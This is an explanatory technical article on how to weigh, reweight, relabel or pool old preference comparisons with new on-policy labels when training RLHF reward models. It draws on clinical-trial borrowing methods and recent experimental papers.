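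Researchers can detect the shift by looking at a treatment with patients enrolled in both periods. If results improved by four points while the treatment stayed the same, they might subtract four points from later patients' results in every group. This assumes the shift affected all groups equally.

A preference team can do something similar with repeated comparisons between two fixed sources, like those Stiennon and colleagues used to catch drift. If the rate at which raters choose the longer response falls by four points on these *anchor* comparisons, the team lowers its old rate by four points too. But the correction has its own random error. With 500 new anchor labels, the variance of the corrected rate is at least *s*²/500, so the 100,000 old labels can't be worth more than 500 new ordinary labels, which the team could have bought instead of the anchors. Anchors save money only when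 the team already needs them for another purpose, such as monitoring the raters, just as a platform trial already includes patients on its continuing treatments.

### What a small sample cannot rule out

The best weight depends on the bias, which the team has to estimate from the gap between the old and new rates. The standard error of that gap is *s*√(1/*n* + 1/*m*). With 650 new labels from an audit, it is about two points, which gives a 95 per cent margin of ±3.9 points. Even if the audit finds no gap, the old dataset could have a bias of 3.9 points and be worth about 170 new labels, or have no bias and be worth 100,000. Collecting all 10,000 labels in the budget would narrow the margin to ±1 point and raise the lower figure to about 2,300.

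A common shortcut is *test-then-pool*. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* describes it as testing whether the old and new control groups differ, then merging the data if the test finds no significant difference. But merging beats discarding the old data only if the bias is smaller than one standard error of the gap, and a test at the 5 per cent level doesn't find a significant difference until the observed gap reaches nearly two standard errors. If the true bias is two standard errors, or 1.05 points with all 10,000 new labels, the test misses it about 48 per cent of the time. Merging then gives an estimate about as accurate as one from 2,700 new labels alone.

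Dynamic methods depend on the same noisy gap. Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, work through a trial of 40 children that borrows data from 40 adults, 12 of whom (30 per cent) responded to treatment. Their adaptive power prior gives the adult data full weight if 9 to 16 of the children respond, so it treats response rates from 22.5 to 40 per cent as full agreement.

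A robust mixture prior can also be slow to discount old data. Suppose 55 per cent of the example team's old labels favoured the longer response, and the team gives the old-data prior and a vague prior equal starting weights. If 53 per cent of 650 new labels favour the longer response, the weight on the old-data prior rises to about 93 per cent, even though a true bias of two points would make the old data worth only 620 labels. If the new rate is 50 per cent, the weight falls only to 44 per cent and the combined estimate is 52 per cent. The vague prior spreads its probability over every rate from 0 to 100 per cent, so it predicts any particular result poorly, and worse than a moderately wrong prior does. A ten-point gap would reduce the old data's weight to almost nothing, but a team would notice a gap that large without a mixture prior.

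The team can't determine the size of a small bias from the data, so it should calculate how large a bias would change its conclusion. *Testing for treatment effect twice using internal and external controls* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposes such a sensitivity analysis for trials. If the old rate has half the weight in a combined estimate of 52 per cent, an upward bias of four points in the old data is enough to bring the corrected estimate down to 50. If an audit of 650 labels, with a margin of 3.9 points, found no gap, it would just about rule out a bias that large. It would not rule out a two-point bias, which could overturn a closer result.

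### More power means more false positives

Sometimes the team needs a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a new model is better than the last. A false positive then means deciding that the new model is better when it isn't. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues prove that, for many standard tests, borrowing from old data can't increase the power to detect a real improvement without also increasing false positives, even if the method discards old data that conflict with the new.

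The proof relies on the old data being fixed before the new trial starts. Any rule for borrowing from that data, however elaborate, then amounts to a list of new results that will count as success. For many simple questions, statisticians already know which list gives the highest power at a given false-positive rate, and it comes from a test that uses only the new data, so no borrowing rule can have more power at that rate.

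In the trial of 40 children, researchers want to show that the response rate exceeds 20 per cent. Without the adult data, they need 13 responders. A power prior that counts each adult as half a patient and a robust mixture prior each lower that number to 12, and the adaptive power prior lowers it to 11.

| Responders needed | False-positive rate if the true response rate is 20% | Power if the true response rate is 30% |
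|---|---|---|
| 13 | 4.3% | 42% |
| 12 | 8.8% | 56% |
| 11 | 16% | 69% |

To bring the false-positive rate back below 5 per cent, the researchers must require 13 responders again, as they did without the adult data. They could also have gained the same power without any adult data by lowering the requirement to 11. *Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials* (Kopp-Schneider, Wiesenfarth and Calderazzo, 2023) therefore recommends comparing a borrowing method with an ordinary test that has the same false-positive rate. In Pan's simulations, strong drift in the past data raised the false-positive rate of a robust mixture prior from its 2.5 per cent target to 10 per cent.

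The proof covers only questions for which a single best test exists. *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (2026) describes an exception, trials that test one drug in several diseases at once. In these trials, no single test is best against every pattern of effects, so sharing information between the groups can increase power for the patterns researchers care about most. A team estimating win rates for several groups of prompts from the same batch of new labels can similarly share information between those groups, but this doesn't help it borrow from a fixed old dataset.

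Kopp-Schneider and colleagues still see a place for borrowing, because using old data makes a wrong decision less likely when those data are reliable, whereas a false-positive guarantee has to hold even if they are misleading. The FDA draft similarly accepts that some trials that borrow need not hold the usual false-positive rate. *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs* (Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise in which the permitted increase in false positives depends on the observed conflict between old and new data.

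The disagreement is over how far to trust the old data, which should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. The example team should use only new labels to decide whether to release a model, because a false positive would give users a worse model. It can rely more on the old data for estimates that only guide the next experiment.

### From one number to a reward model

The formula for *k* applies to estimating one number, but a reward model learns many preferences from the same comparisons. If raters' preference for longer responses has shifted by five points while their preference for correct arithmetic has stayed the same, the old dataset would be worth about 100 new labels for estimating the first preference and perhaps tens of thousands for the second.

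If the example team's old data were worth only 100 labels for every purpose, its old reward model's accuracy should be close to chance, as it was for Gao and colleagues' models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. But in the audit example, the model still agrees with raters on 67 per cent of new pairs, so it has learned something that carries over.

Some algorithms discount old labels as they learn. *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) presents warmPref-PS, which starts from old comparisons and then learns from new numerical scores. The algorithm describes the old rater's competence with two numbers. *Deliberateness* is how consistently the rater picks the response they think is better, ranging from zero (random choice) to infinity (perfect consistency). *Knowledgeability*, λ, is how closely the rater's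 idea of a good response matches the true one.

The algorithm fits the old rater's reward weights to the old comparisons and the true reward weights to the new scores, and it adds a penalty of λ²/2 times the squared distance between the two sets. A higher λ keeps the two sets closer together, so the old comparisons have more influence on the final estimate. If there is only one weight to learn and a new score has variance σ², even unlimited old comparisons are worth at most σ²λ² new scores. This is the earlier ceiling of *s*²/*b*², with 1/λ as the typical size of the bias.

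At each step, warmPref-PS adds random noise to the fit, chooses the option that then looks best and observes its score. The noise makes it try options whose value is still uncertain. Agnihotri and colleagues tested it on synthetic problems, typically with ten options described by four features, and averaged the results over five runs. They measured *regret*, the total reward lost by not always choosing the best option. Five old comparisons from a mediocre rater reduced regret by 25 to 50 per cent. The method also outperformed the other methods when the researchers gave it the wrong value for either competence number, although its performance fell as the error grew.

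These results don't solve the team's problem of unknown bias. The researchers showed that the algorithm can estimate deliberateness from the old data, but in that test they set λ to 10,000, which describes a rater with almost perfect knowledge. Old comparisons alone can't reveal λ, because a consistent rater with outdated standards looks the same as a consistent rater with current ones. The method also uses a single λ for every feature, so it can't discount the old rater's taste for length more heavily than their preference for correct arithmetic. The experiments involved no language models. Agnihotri's doctoral thesis, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), extends the same idea to PSPL, an algorithm that learns from new comparisons instead of scores.

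Once a team has bought some new labels, it can estimate how many the old dataset is worth for its own reward model. It trains one reward model on the old dataset and others on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 new labels, then tests them all on the random audit set. If the old-data model's accuracy falls between those of the 2,000-label and 4,000-label models, the old dataset is worth between 2,000 and 4,000 new labels for prompts like those in the audit. With 650 audit labels, the estimate will be rough. It also covers only training on the old data alone. Combined with new labels, the old data may add less if both sets contain much of the same information, or more if each covers what the other lacks.

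## Training on old labels: pooling, reweighting and relabelling

The simplest way to use old and new comparisons together is to *pool* them, training one reward model on all of them with equal weight. The formula for equivalent new labels suggests that pooling can waste most of a new sample when the team is estimating a single win rate. Experiments are needed to measure how pooling affects a whole reward model.

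### What pooling adds over several rounds

Wolf and colleagues simulated four rounds of RLHF. In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model picked the better one. The researchers then trained a new reward model, with 70 million or 160 million parameters, and optimised a 410-million-parameter policy against it. They usually repeated each experiment with eight random seeds.

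They compared three training sets for the reward model:

- every comparison so far, which came to 4,000 by the fourth round
- only the latest 1,000 comparisons
- 1,000 comparisons drawn equally from all rounds

Pooling all the labels gave the highest gold scores, most clearly at KL divergences between 50 and 200 nats. In the first round, gold scores fell below zero beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, all three training sets prevented that collapse. The mixed sample of 1,000 did only slightly better than the latest 1,000, which had four seeds instead of eight.

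The mixed sample and the latest data were the same size, so the small difference between them comes from including older comparisons. The pooled set had the same mixture as the sample but four times as many comparisons, and it did clearly better, so much of the benefit of pooling may come from quantity. If so, 4,000 fresh comparisons might have done as well as the pooled set, but the experiment did not test this.

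The example team should expect less from pooling, because it can already train on 10,000 new comparisons, and a reward model with only 1,000 has much more to gain from extra data. Wolf and colleagues also restarted the policy from the same initial model in every round of this comparison, so each new policy probably produced responses like those in the earlier rounds as it trained, which would have kept the old comparisons relevant. A team that continues training its latest policy may get less from them. Continuing also carries a risk, because when the researchers did so with the mixed sample, the policy overoptimised early and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round.

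Because the gold model's standards never changed, the experiment gives no support for pooling labels made under superseded instructions.

With pooling, reward-model training takes longer each round, so Wolf and colleagues tried combining the reward models from different rounds instead. With the 70-million-parameter models, averaging their scores or their parameters did no better than using the latest model alone. With the larger models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score did nearly as well as pooling by the fourth round. A team that kept its old reward models but lost the comparisons they were trained on could try combining the models' scores in these ways.

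Meta pools its data in production. Nie and colleagues describe reward models trained on every batch collected up to a given date. They tested these models on data from all batches up to late December 2024. Accuracy rose from 65.2 per cent for the September model to 74.6 per cent for the December model on static chat comparisons, and from 57.3 to 65.0 per cent on interactive ones. Each new batch improved accuracy on comparisons from that batch but added little on earlier ones. This suggests that new batches contain preferences the old ones lack, but it does not show how much the old batches help with new conversations. Measuring that would require a comparison with a model trained only on recent data.

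### Giving the old dataset less weight

A team can keep the old data but give them less weight than the new data by multiplying the training loss on each old comparison by a number *a* between 0 and 1. With 100,000 old comparisons and 10,000 new ones, setting *a* to 0.1 gives the two datasets equal total weight.

To choose *a*, the team can set aside 1,000 of the new comparisons, train reward models with *a* at 0, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and keep the model that best predicts those 1,000. It should not use the random audit set for this, because the best of five scores on any set tends to overstate the model's accuracy, and the audit set has to give an unbiased final check.

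A single value of *a* treats every old comparison alike, although some may closely resemble what the current model writes and others may not. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives an upper limit on the policy's error that falls with either a larger number of relevant comparisons or comparisons closer to the policy's own responses. The paper gives no rule for dividing a label budget between the two. Reweighting individual pairs is meant to make the old data better match the policy's responses without buying new labels.

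### Importance weighting, step by step

The team wants a reward model with low average loss on pairs the current policy would generate, but its old pairs came from an earlier policy. The importance weights described earlier as a warning sign can also correct for this difference if the team multiplies each old pair's loss by its weight.

The probability of finding a particular labelled pair in a dataset is the product of four probabilities: that the prompt comes up, that the policy writes the chosen response, that it writes the rejected response, and that the rater prefers the chosen one. Dividing this product for the new policy by the same product for the old policy gives the weight. If the prompts and raters are the same, their probabilities cancel, which leaves

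*w* = [π_new(chosen) / π_old(chosen)] × [π_new(rejected) / π_old(rejected)]

where π(response) is a policy's probability of writing that response to the prompt. The team multiplies each pair's loss by *w* and trains as usual.

Suppose the old policy wrote short answers 90 per cent of the time and long ones 10 per cent, while the new policy writes each half the time. If the answers within each kind are otherwise similar, the 100,000 old pairs get these weights:

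| Pair | Old pairs | Share of old pairs | Share under the new policy | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two short answers | 81,000 | 81% | 25% | 0.31 | 25,000 |
| One short, one long | 18,000 | 18% | 50% | 2.8 | 50,000 |
| Two long answers | 1,000 | 1% | 25% | 25 | 25,000 |

The weighted totals match the new policy's mixture, but 1,000 pairs now account for a quarter of the total weight, so the effective sample size falls to about 13,000.

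These weights can't correct for new topics or new instructions to raters, because the prompt and rater terms cancel only if neither has changed. They would multiply an outdated label by 25 just as they would a correct one.

Weighting also helps only if the reward model is too limited to match the raters on every kind of response. With enough data, a model flexible enough to do so would learn the same scores under any positive weights. A limited model will score some responses wrongly, and the weights determine which ones. Ackermann and colleagues prove that ordinary training settles on the model's best fit to the old policy's responses, even with unlimited data, while weighted training approaches its best fit to the new policy's. But weighting increases random error. In their proof, the upper limit on the error grows in proportion to the largest weight, so if that weight doubles, keeping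 the same guarantee takes about four times as many comparisons.

### Testing off-policy corrected reward modelling

Ackermann and colleagues turned this idea into a method called *off-policy corrected reward modelling*. They first trained a reward model on 278,496 pairs from the initial model, labelled by a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters. They then optimised the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, until it had generated 100,000 training responses. At that point they reweighted the original pairs, retrained the reward model on them and resumed training the policy. The method needs no new labels after the first stage.

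The main test used Pythia 1B, a small open language model, to summarise Reddit posts. The gold model preferred its summaries to the reference summaries 62.9 per cent of the time after ordinary PPO and 73.6 per cent after three stages of the new method, averaged over three seeds. Single runs with three other models showed gains of 9 to 28 points on summaries, but only about 3 points on chatbot instructions. With GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge instead of the gold model, the win rate rose from 57.0 to 70.4 per cent. The extra steps added about a fifth to the training time.

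The method changes more than the weights, however. PPO normally includes a penalty for moving away from the initial model, measured by KL divergence. At each new stage, Ackermann and colleagues measured the penalty from the current policy instead, which lets the policy move further. They also reset the *value function*, PPO's running estimate of the reward to expect. They tested these changes separately with one seed:

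| Method | Win rate against reference summaries |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the value function reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the new KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Changing the KL reference while keeping the original reward model produced 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. The remaining 4.2 points are hard to interpret from one seed, because win rates in the main test had standard deviations of about 2 to 3 points between seeds. Weakening the KL penalty in ordinary PPO also improved its gold score, but not to the level of the full method.

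The weights were also almost uniform. Raw weights vary enormously for long responses, so the researchers adjusted them so that none exceeded 10, then flattened them by raising each to the power of 0.001. No pair could then count for more than about 1.002 times as much as an unweighted pair. Very small weights also ended up close to 1. If the new policy is a third less likely than the old one to write each token of two 100-token responses, the raw weight is below 10⁻³⁵, but the flattened weight is 0.92.

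Stronger weights did not clearly help. In another set of two-stage runs, powers of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3, 70.0, 74.3 and 72.2 per cent, against 64.4 per cent for PPO. The ablation did not include a run that retrained the reward model with equal weights, which would have isolated the effect of the weighting. The results therefore support the whole procedure in simulation more than they support importance weights. A team can also try the new KL reference without any weights.

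Calculating the weights also requires the old policy's probability for every old response. The example team can get these probabilities only if it recorded them or kept the earlier model, and it can't get them for responses bought from an outside source.

### Reweighting without the old model

In *WPO*, Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) avoid this obstacle by using only the current policy's probabilities. Their method, weighted preference optimisation, applies direct preference optimisation with more weight on pairs that the current policy would be likely to generate.

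The weighting method uses the average log probability per token instead of the total, so that long responses don't get tiny weights. It then divides each token's probability by the value expected for a token sampled from the policy at that point. This keeps typical output from the current policy near a weight of 1, even on prompts where the policy is unsure what to write.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on about 63,000 public comparisons of other models' responses, using an AI judge and five seeds. It raised the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 20.6 to 24.4 per cent for a Mistral model and from 28.2 to 33.8 per cent for a Llama model. In a further test, weighting by the rejected response alone did about as well as weighting by both responses, while weighting by the chosen response alone usually did worse than no weighting. Old examples of mistakes therefore seem most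 useful when the current model still makes those mistakes.

Ackermann and colleagues point out that these weights are an exact correction only if the old model was equally likely to write every response, which is not true of any useful language model. In their own experiments, weighted preference optimisation beat the unweighted version in three of six settings and did worse in the other three. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method still does worse than training on the current model's responses. When the dataset included such responses and some from GPT-4 Turbo, even the unweighted method reached 37.9 per cent for the Mistral model.

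### Limiting the damage from gaps in the data

If the old data provide little information about some kinds of response, a *pessimistic reward model* gives those responses low scores. The policy then earns less reward for exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes an ordinary reward model. At each step, a base policy writes 64 responses to a prompt and the current reward model scores them. Training lowers the score of the highest-scoring response relative to that of a response from a reference policy. A second term penalises the reward model for predicting the old comparisons badly, so a response keeps a high score only if those comparisons support it.

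They compared the fine-tuned and ordinary reward models on Reddit summaries, with and without the usual KL penalty. An AI judge compared the results with human-written summaries:

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the penalty, the pessimistic model prevented a collapse. But its best result was only 0.6 points higher than an ordinary reward model achieved with the penalty, so most of the benefit comes from preventing collapse rather than improving the policy. The accompanying proof compares the result only with policies that the old data cover. For the example team, pessimism could discourage bad long answers when the data contain few of them, but it might also discourage good ones.

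Other methods update the reward model using the policy's own output and no new human labels. Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, create artificial comparisons from the policy's current responses. In one version, they group sampled answers by meaning, pair an answer from a large group with one from another group, and treat the first as better. They report gains on three benchmarks. When Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented this version, its average win rate on summaries with Pythia 1B was 57.1 per cent, below PPO's 62.9, and varied widely between seeds. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model from the policy's samples during training, and *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model. These methods can adapt a reward model to new text, but none of them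 can detect a change in people's standards.

### Relabelling by people

If the labelling standards have changed, the team needs new judgements, which it can get by relabelling old pairs. This works best when the change is narrow. If 5,000 of the example team's old pairs concern medical advice and only the rules for medical advice have changed, the team can relabel them all with half its budget and keep the other 95,000 labels. If the instructions have changed throughout, the full budget of 10,000 labels covers only a tenth of the dataset.

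One contradictory label doesn't prove that the old one is out of date. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. We would expect this rate if each choice independently matched the person's settled preference 80 per cent of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. On the same assumption, the majority of three choices would match it about 90 per cent of the time, at three times the cost. The sample was small and the comparisons concerned how assistants use memories of their users, so the rate for other tasks could differ.

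When a new label contradicts the old one, the team should therefore replace the old label only if the rule has changed. If the rule is the same, the team should keep both labels, so that training draws the two responses' scores together instead of following the most recent rater.

Raters should also make a new choice instead of approving or rejecting an existing label. In experiments for *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators failed to notice when researchers had swapped their stated preferences, and raters who see an old label might accept it just as easily. Reward models also learned from the wrong labels without any visible change in the standard metrics, so a team's usual tests may not reveal the problem.

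### AI labels with selected human corrections

When too many labels are out of date for people to replace, an AI model can relabel everything under the new instructions while people correct the cases it probably got wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, test a method of this kind:

1. An AI model labels every pair according to written criteria.
2. The researchers train a reward model on those labels. For each pair, they subtract the score of the response the AI rejected from the score of the one it chose.
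3. A large positive difference suggests an easy pair with a correct label. A negative one means that the AI's label conflicts with patterns in its other labels. The researchers automatically reverse the labels with the most negative differences and send the next lowest to people.
4. They train a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels with large positive differences. They leave out many of the uncertain AI labels in between.
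5. They repeat the process several times, then use the last reward model to label the whole dataset.

On Anthropic's comparisons of assistant responses, GPT-4o's labels alone were 74.7 per cent accurate. Human labels for 6 per cent of the dataset raised the reward model's accuracy to 89.6 per cent. On Reddit summaries, human labels for 7 per cent of the dataset raised accuracy from 78.8 to 88.0 per cent. The researchers then trained policies on each set of labels and had an AI judge compare them with a model trained without preferences:

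| Training labels | Win rate, assistant responses | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, with randomly chosen human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| AI, with selected human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The repetition and filtering in step 4 were essential. In a test with a weaker AI labeller, the full method reached 87.7 per cent accuracy on assistant responses after five iterations. Without repetition and filtering, it reached 75.8 per cent, almost the same as with no human labels. The example team's new labels could have just as little effect if the team simply adds them to a much larger set of outdated ones.

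The accuracy figures are probably optimistic. The experiments took their "human" labels from existing datasets instead of collecting new ones. The researchers first trained a reward model on those labels and reversed the ones it disagreed with, which were 25 per cent of the assistant labels and 20 per cent of the summary labels. They did this to remove mistakes, and it improved the policies they trained. But it also made the labels easier for a reward model to predict than real people's choices would be, so 6 or 7 per cent may not be enough with real raters.

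At the reported rates, the example team would need 6,000 to 7,000 human labels to correct its 100,000 pairs. After also using 1,300 labels for an audit, it would have 1,700 to 2,700 left for the current model's responses. The corrected pairs can't also serve as a random audit set, because they are chosen for being unusually hard.

However accurate it is, relabelling corrects only for changed raters and instructions, not for missing responses or topics.

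### Choosing a method from the audit

| Audit outcome | How to train on the old data | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| The old data still fit | Pool old and new comparisons, and test lower weights for the old ones | Needs some new comparisons for choosing the weight |
| Responses have changed, but the old data include some like the current ones | Test importance weights or weighted preference optimisation against plain pooling | Raters and prompts must be the same; importance weights also need the old model's probabilities |
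| Responses have changed, and the old data include none like the current ones | Keep the old data for what they still cover, with a KL penalty or a pessimistic reward model | Only new comparisons can fill the gap |
| The mix of prompts has changed | Weight each topic by its current share divided by its old share | Every current topic must appear in the old data |
| A few rules have changed | Have people relabel the affected pairs, or remove them | The team must be able to identify those pairs |
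| Instructions have changed throughout | Relabel with AI and have people correct selected pairs | The AI labeller must follow the new instructions reasonably well |

If both the responses and the instructions have changed, the team should relabel before it reweights. In the earlier example, each comparison of two long answers had a weight of 25. If the new instructions changed how raters should judge long answers, reweighting first would multiply the influence of the labels that are now wrong. Relabelling all 1,000 pairs of long answers would take only a tenth of the budget.

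## What labels on the current model's outputs add

Labelling the current model's outputs adds new responses to the data, which reweighting or relabelling the old responses can't do. But the team can also have the current model write new responses and score them with the old reward model, as in ordinary RLHF. This is cheaper, so new human labels are worth buying only for what they add beyond the old reward model's scores.

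Ziegler and colleagues found in 2019 that labels gathered in advance were enough to teach a model simple style changes, but that summarisation needed labels gathered during training. Anthropic and Meta later collected labels in roughly weekly batches. *Llama 2* explains that Meta used its latest chat models to write the responses for new batches because the reward model's accuracy would otherwise fall as the chat models changed.

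Bai and colleagues tested whether newer comparisons help even when they don't increase the total amount of data. They trained two policies with identical settings on equal-sized datasets, one with comparisons from only their earliest policies and the other with an even mixture from all three of their successive sets of policies. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained on the mixture. But the later policies also wrote better responses, so it's unclear whether the newer comparisons helped because they were closer to the current policy or because the responses were better.

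### New responses with old labels

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) measured what new responses add when nobody buys new labels. The experiments used four public datasets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and chatbot conversations. For each dataset, an 11-billion-parameter gold model relabelled every pair of responses, and the researchers trained 770-million-parameter policies in two ways. The *offline* policy trained directly on the relabelled pairs. The *online* policy wrote two new responses to each prompt during training, and a preference model, smaller than the gold model and trained on the same relabelled pairs, picked the better one. Both policies used the same loss function, which is related to direct preference optimisation (DPO).

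At the same KL divergence, the online policies generally did better, and they reached a higher peak on all four datasets. The difference was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two. The researchers tried many settings for the offline method and only one for the online method, so poor tuning of the offline method probably doesn't explain the difference.

They then tested whether the online policy did better because its responses covered more possibilities. They saved every pair from the online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them offline. The shuffled pairs gave little improvement over the original offline data, except on chatbot conversations, even though the same pairs in their original order would have reproduced the online run exactly. The policy therefore benefited from seeing each pair when it was likely to write similar responses itself. A small amount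 of shuffling didn't hurt performance, so the responses don't have to come from the exact current version of the policy.

Training on better responses did not close the gap either. The finished online policy generated both responses in each pair, and the gold model labelled them. A policy trained offline on these pairs improved only slightly on its starting point. Pairs worked better when at least one response came from the starting model or a model close to it. A team using DPO should therefore be careful about buying comparisons of a much stronger model's answers, because its own model may learn little from them directly.

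The result on coverage depends on the training method and the size of the model. When Tang and colleagues trained policies only to imitate the winning response, the shuffled online pairs worked about as well as online training. The difference between the two also narrowed with larger policies on two of the three tasks. Coverage may therefore explain more of the gap for the larger models that developers use now.

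Tajwar and colleagues, in *Preference fine-tuning of LLMs should leverage suboptimal, on-policy data* (2024), also found that sampling from the current policy generally helps. But as Tang and colleagues note, Tajwar's team found no clear advantage from online training when the old dataset already contains the kinds of responses that the reward model scores highest.

None of these gains required new human judgements. But the online policy still overoptimised eventually, as it moved away from the original pairs and the preference model became less accurate. New labels can correct the preference model where it has started to fail.

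### How much coverage each method needs

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason why offline training needs better data. The paper assumes that the reference model wrote the responses in the old dataset, and it measures coverage by dividing the new policy's probability of writing a response by the reference model's. If the new policy writes a response 20 per cent of the time and the reference model writes it 1 per cent of the time, the ratio is 20. A high ratio means that the policy relies heavily on a response that the dataset contains little information about.

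Let *C* be the largest ratio over all prompts and responses. *Global coverage* requires *C* to stay below some limit for every possible policy. *Local coverage* requires this only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. If ε is the mean squared error of the learned scores on the reference model's responses, the final policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times

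*C*√ε

DPO needs the global value of *C* for this guarantee. RLHF with a separate reward model needs only the local value, which is never larger.

DPO can shift probability to a response that no rater has seen. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the reference model sometimes writes the first or second but never the third. DPO defines a response's score as β times the logarithm of the ratio between its new and old probabilities, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. If β is 0.1 and the learned scores for the first two responses are both too low by just 0.01, those responses end up with exp(−0.1), or about 90.5 per cent, of the total probability. The other 9.5 per cent goes to the third response. The training loss stays the same because it depends only on the gap between the first two scores.

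RLHF avoids this failure because it measures the KL penalty on responses that the new policy writes. The proof assumes that the reward model's scores lie between −*R* and *R*. At the end of training, the policy's average score minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model must be at least as high as the reference model's average score. The two average scores can differ by at most 2*R*, so the KL divergence is at most 2*R*/β. If *R* is 5 and β is 0.1, the limit is 100 nats. This limit is loose enough that a policy within it can still make some responses vastly more likely than before, so Song and colleagues have to assume that the local value of *C* is reasonably small.

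HyPO is a way to improve DPO without new labels. It trains on the old comparisons as usual but adds a KL penalty measured on new, unlabelled responses from the current policy. On Reddit summaries, averaged over three seeds, it raised the win rate from 42.2 to 46.4 per cent for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 44.4 to 50.5 per cent for a 2.8-billion-parameter one, but it still did worse than PPO. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it raised the length-adjusted win rate on a chat benchmark from 28.4 to 30.7 per cent. On another benchmark, DPO lowered the model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. A team that uses DPO can try HyPO before paying for more labels.

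On-policy labels improve the guarantee by lowering *C*. Suppose the example team adds 10,000 comparisons of the current policy's responses to its 100,000 old comparisons. One in eleven responses in the combined dataset then comes from the current policy, so the ratio for that policy can't exceed 11, however different its responses are from the old ones. Without the new comparisons, the ratio could be in the millions. The limit of 11 applies only to the policy that generated the new responses, and it weakens as training continues.

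The formula also shows why a few well-placed comparisons can improve the guarantee as much as many others. In simple statistical models, ε is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, so √ε is inversely proportional to the square root of that number. Cutting *C* to a tenth then improves the guarantee as much as collecting a hundred times as many comparisons of the old kind. The guarantee only limits the worst case, and actual gains could be much smaller.

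### A tenfold saving in simulation

The largest reported gain from on-policy labels is in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind paper by Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026). They trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts covering writing, coding, mathematics, summarisation and other tasks, with one comparison per prompt. The labels came from a simulated rater, a gold reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. It drew each choice at random with the Bradley–Terry probability, so its labels were noisy like a person's.

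The researchers compared four procedures:

| Procedure | Source of the responses | Timing of training | Choice of pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The initial model | Once, after all the labels | Random |
| Periodic | The latest policy at the start of each round | From the initial models, after every 25,600 labels | Random |
| Online | The current policy | After every 64 labels | Random, from 16 responses |
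| Information-directed | The current policy | After every 64 labels | The most uncertain pair among 16 responses |

The periodic procedure retrained on all the labels gathered so far in each round, and 200,000 labels would make about eight rounds. The online procedures adjusted the existing reward model and policy instead of starting again.

To find uncertain pairs, the information-directed procedure added 100 small prediction networks to the reward model. Each network estimated the probability that the rater would prefer one response to the other, and the procedure chose the pair on which these estimates varied most. For a prompt asking whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, the most uncertain pair was "positive" and "Neutral". The least uncertain was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and a rater's choice between those two would have given the model almost no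 new information.

The simulated rater compared each policy's responses with the initial model's on 1,000 prompts kept out of training. The information-directed procedure, with fewer than 20,000 labels, matched the win rate that the offline procedure reached with 200,000. The periodic and online procedures also did much better than the offline one.

The tenfold gain comes from all the changes combined, and new responses account for only part of it. Comparing the offline and periodic procedures best isolates the effect of new responses, because both use the same training rules. Moving from periodic to online makes the responses more recent but also changes how the policy trains. For example, the online procedure trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses as well as the pair it sent to the rater, and it generates responses to a second batch of prompts without buying labels for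 them. The final step, to information-directed sampling, comes closest to isolating the effect of how pairs are chosen, although it also uses a more complex final layer in the reward model, which did not help the other procedures.

The training method mattered a great deal. When Asghari and colleagues updated the policy directly from new comparisons, without a reward model, it did only somewhat better than offline training. Earlier online methods that used a reward model improved for a while and then collapsed. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but gave worse results than the researchers' own solution, an *affirmative nudge*. Normally, a response becomes more likely if the reward model gives it more than a 50 per cent chance of beating the alternative, and less likely otherwise. The nudge adds a small positive number to this training signal, so a response with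 exactly even chances becomes slightly more likely. A team that buys on-policy labels but trains on them poorly could miss most of the benefit.

The paper also projects a 1,000-fold gain, with 1 million labels matching 1 billion offline ones. This projection extrapolates from fitted curves, extending the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest number of labels in the experiment.

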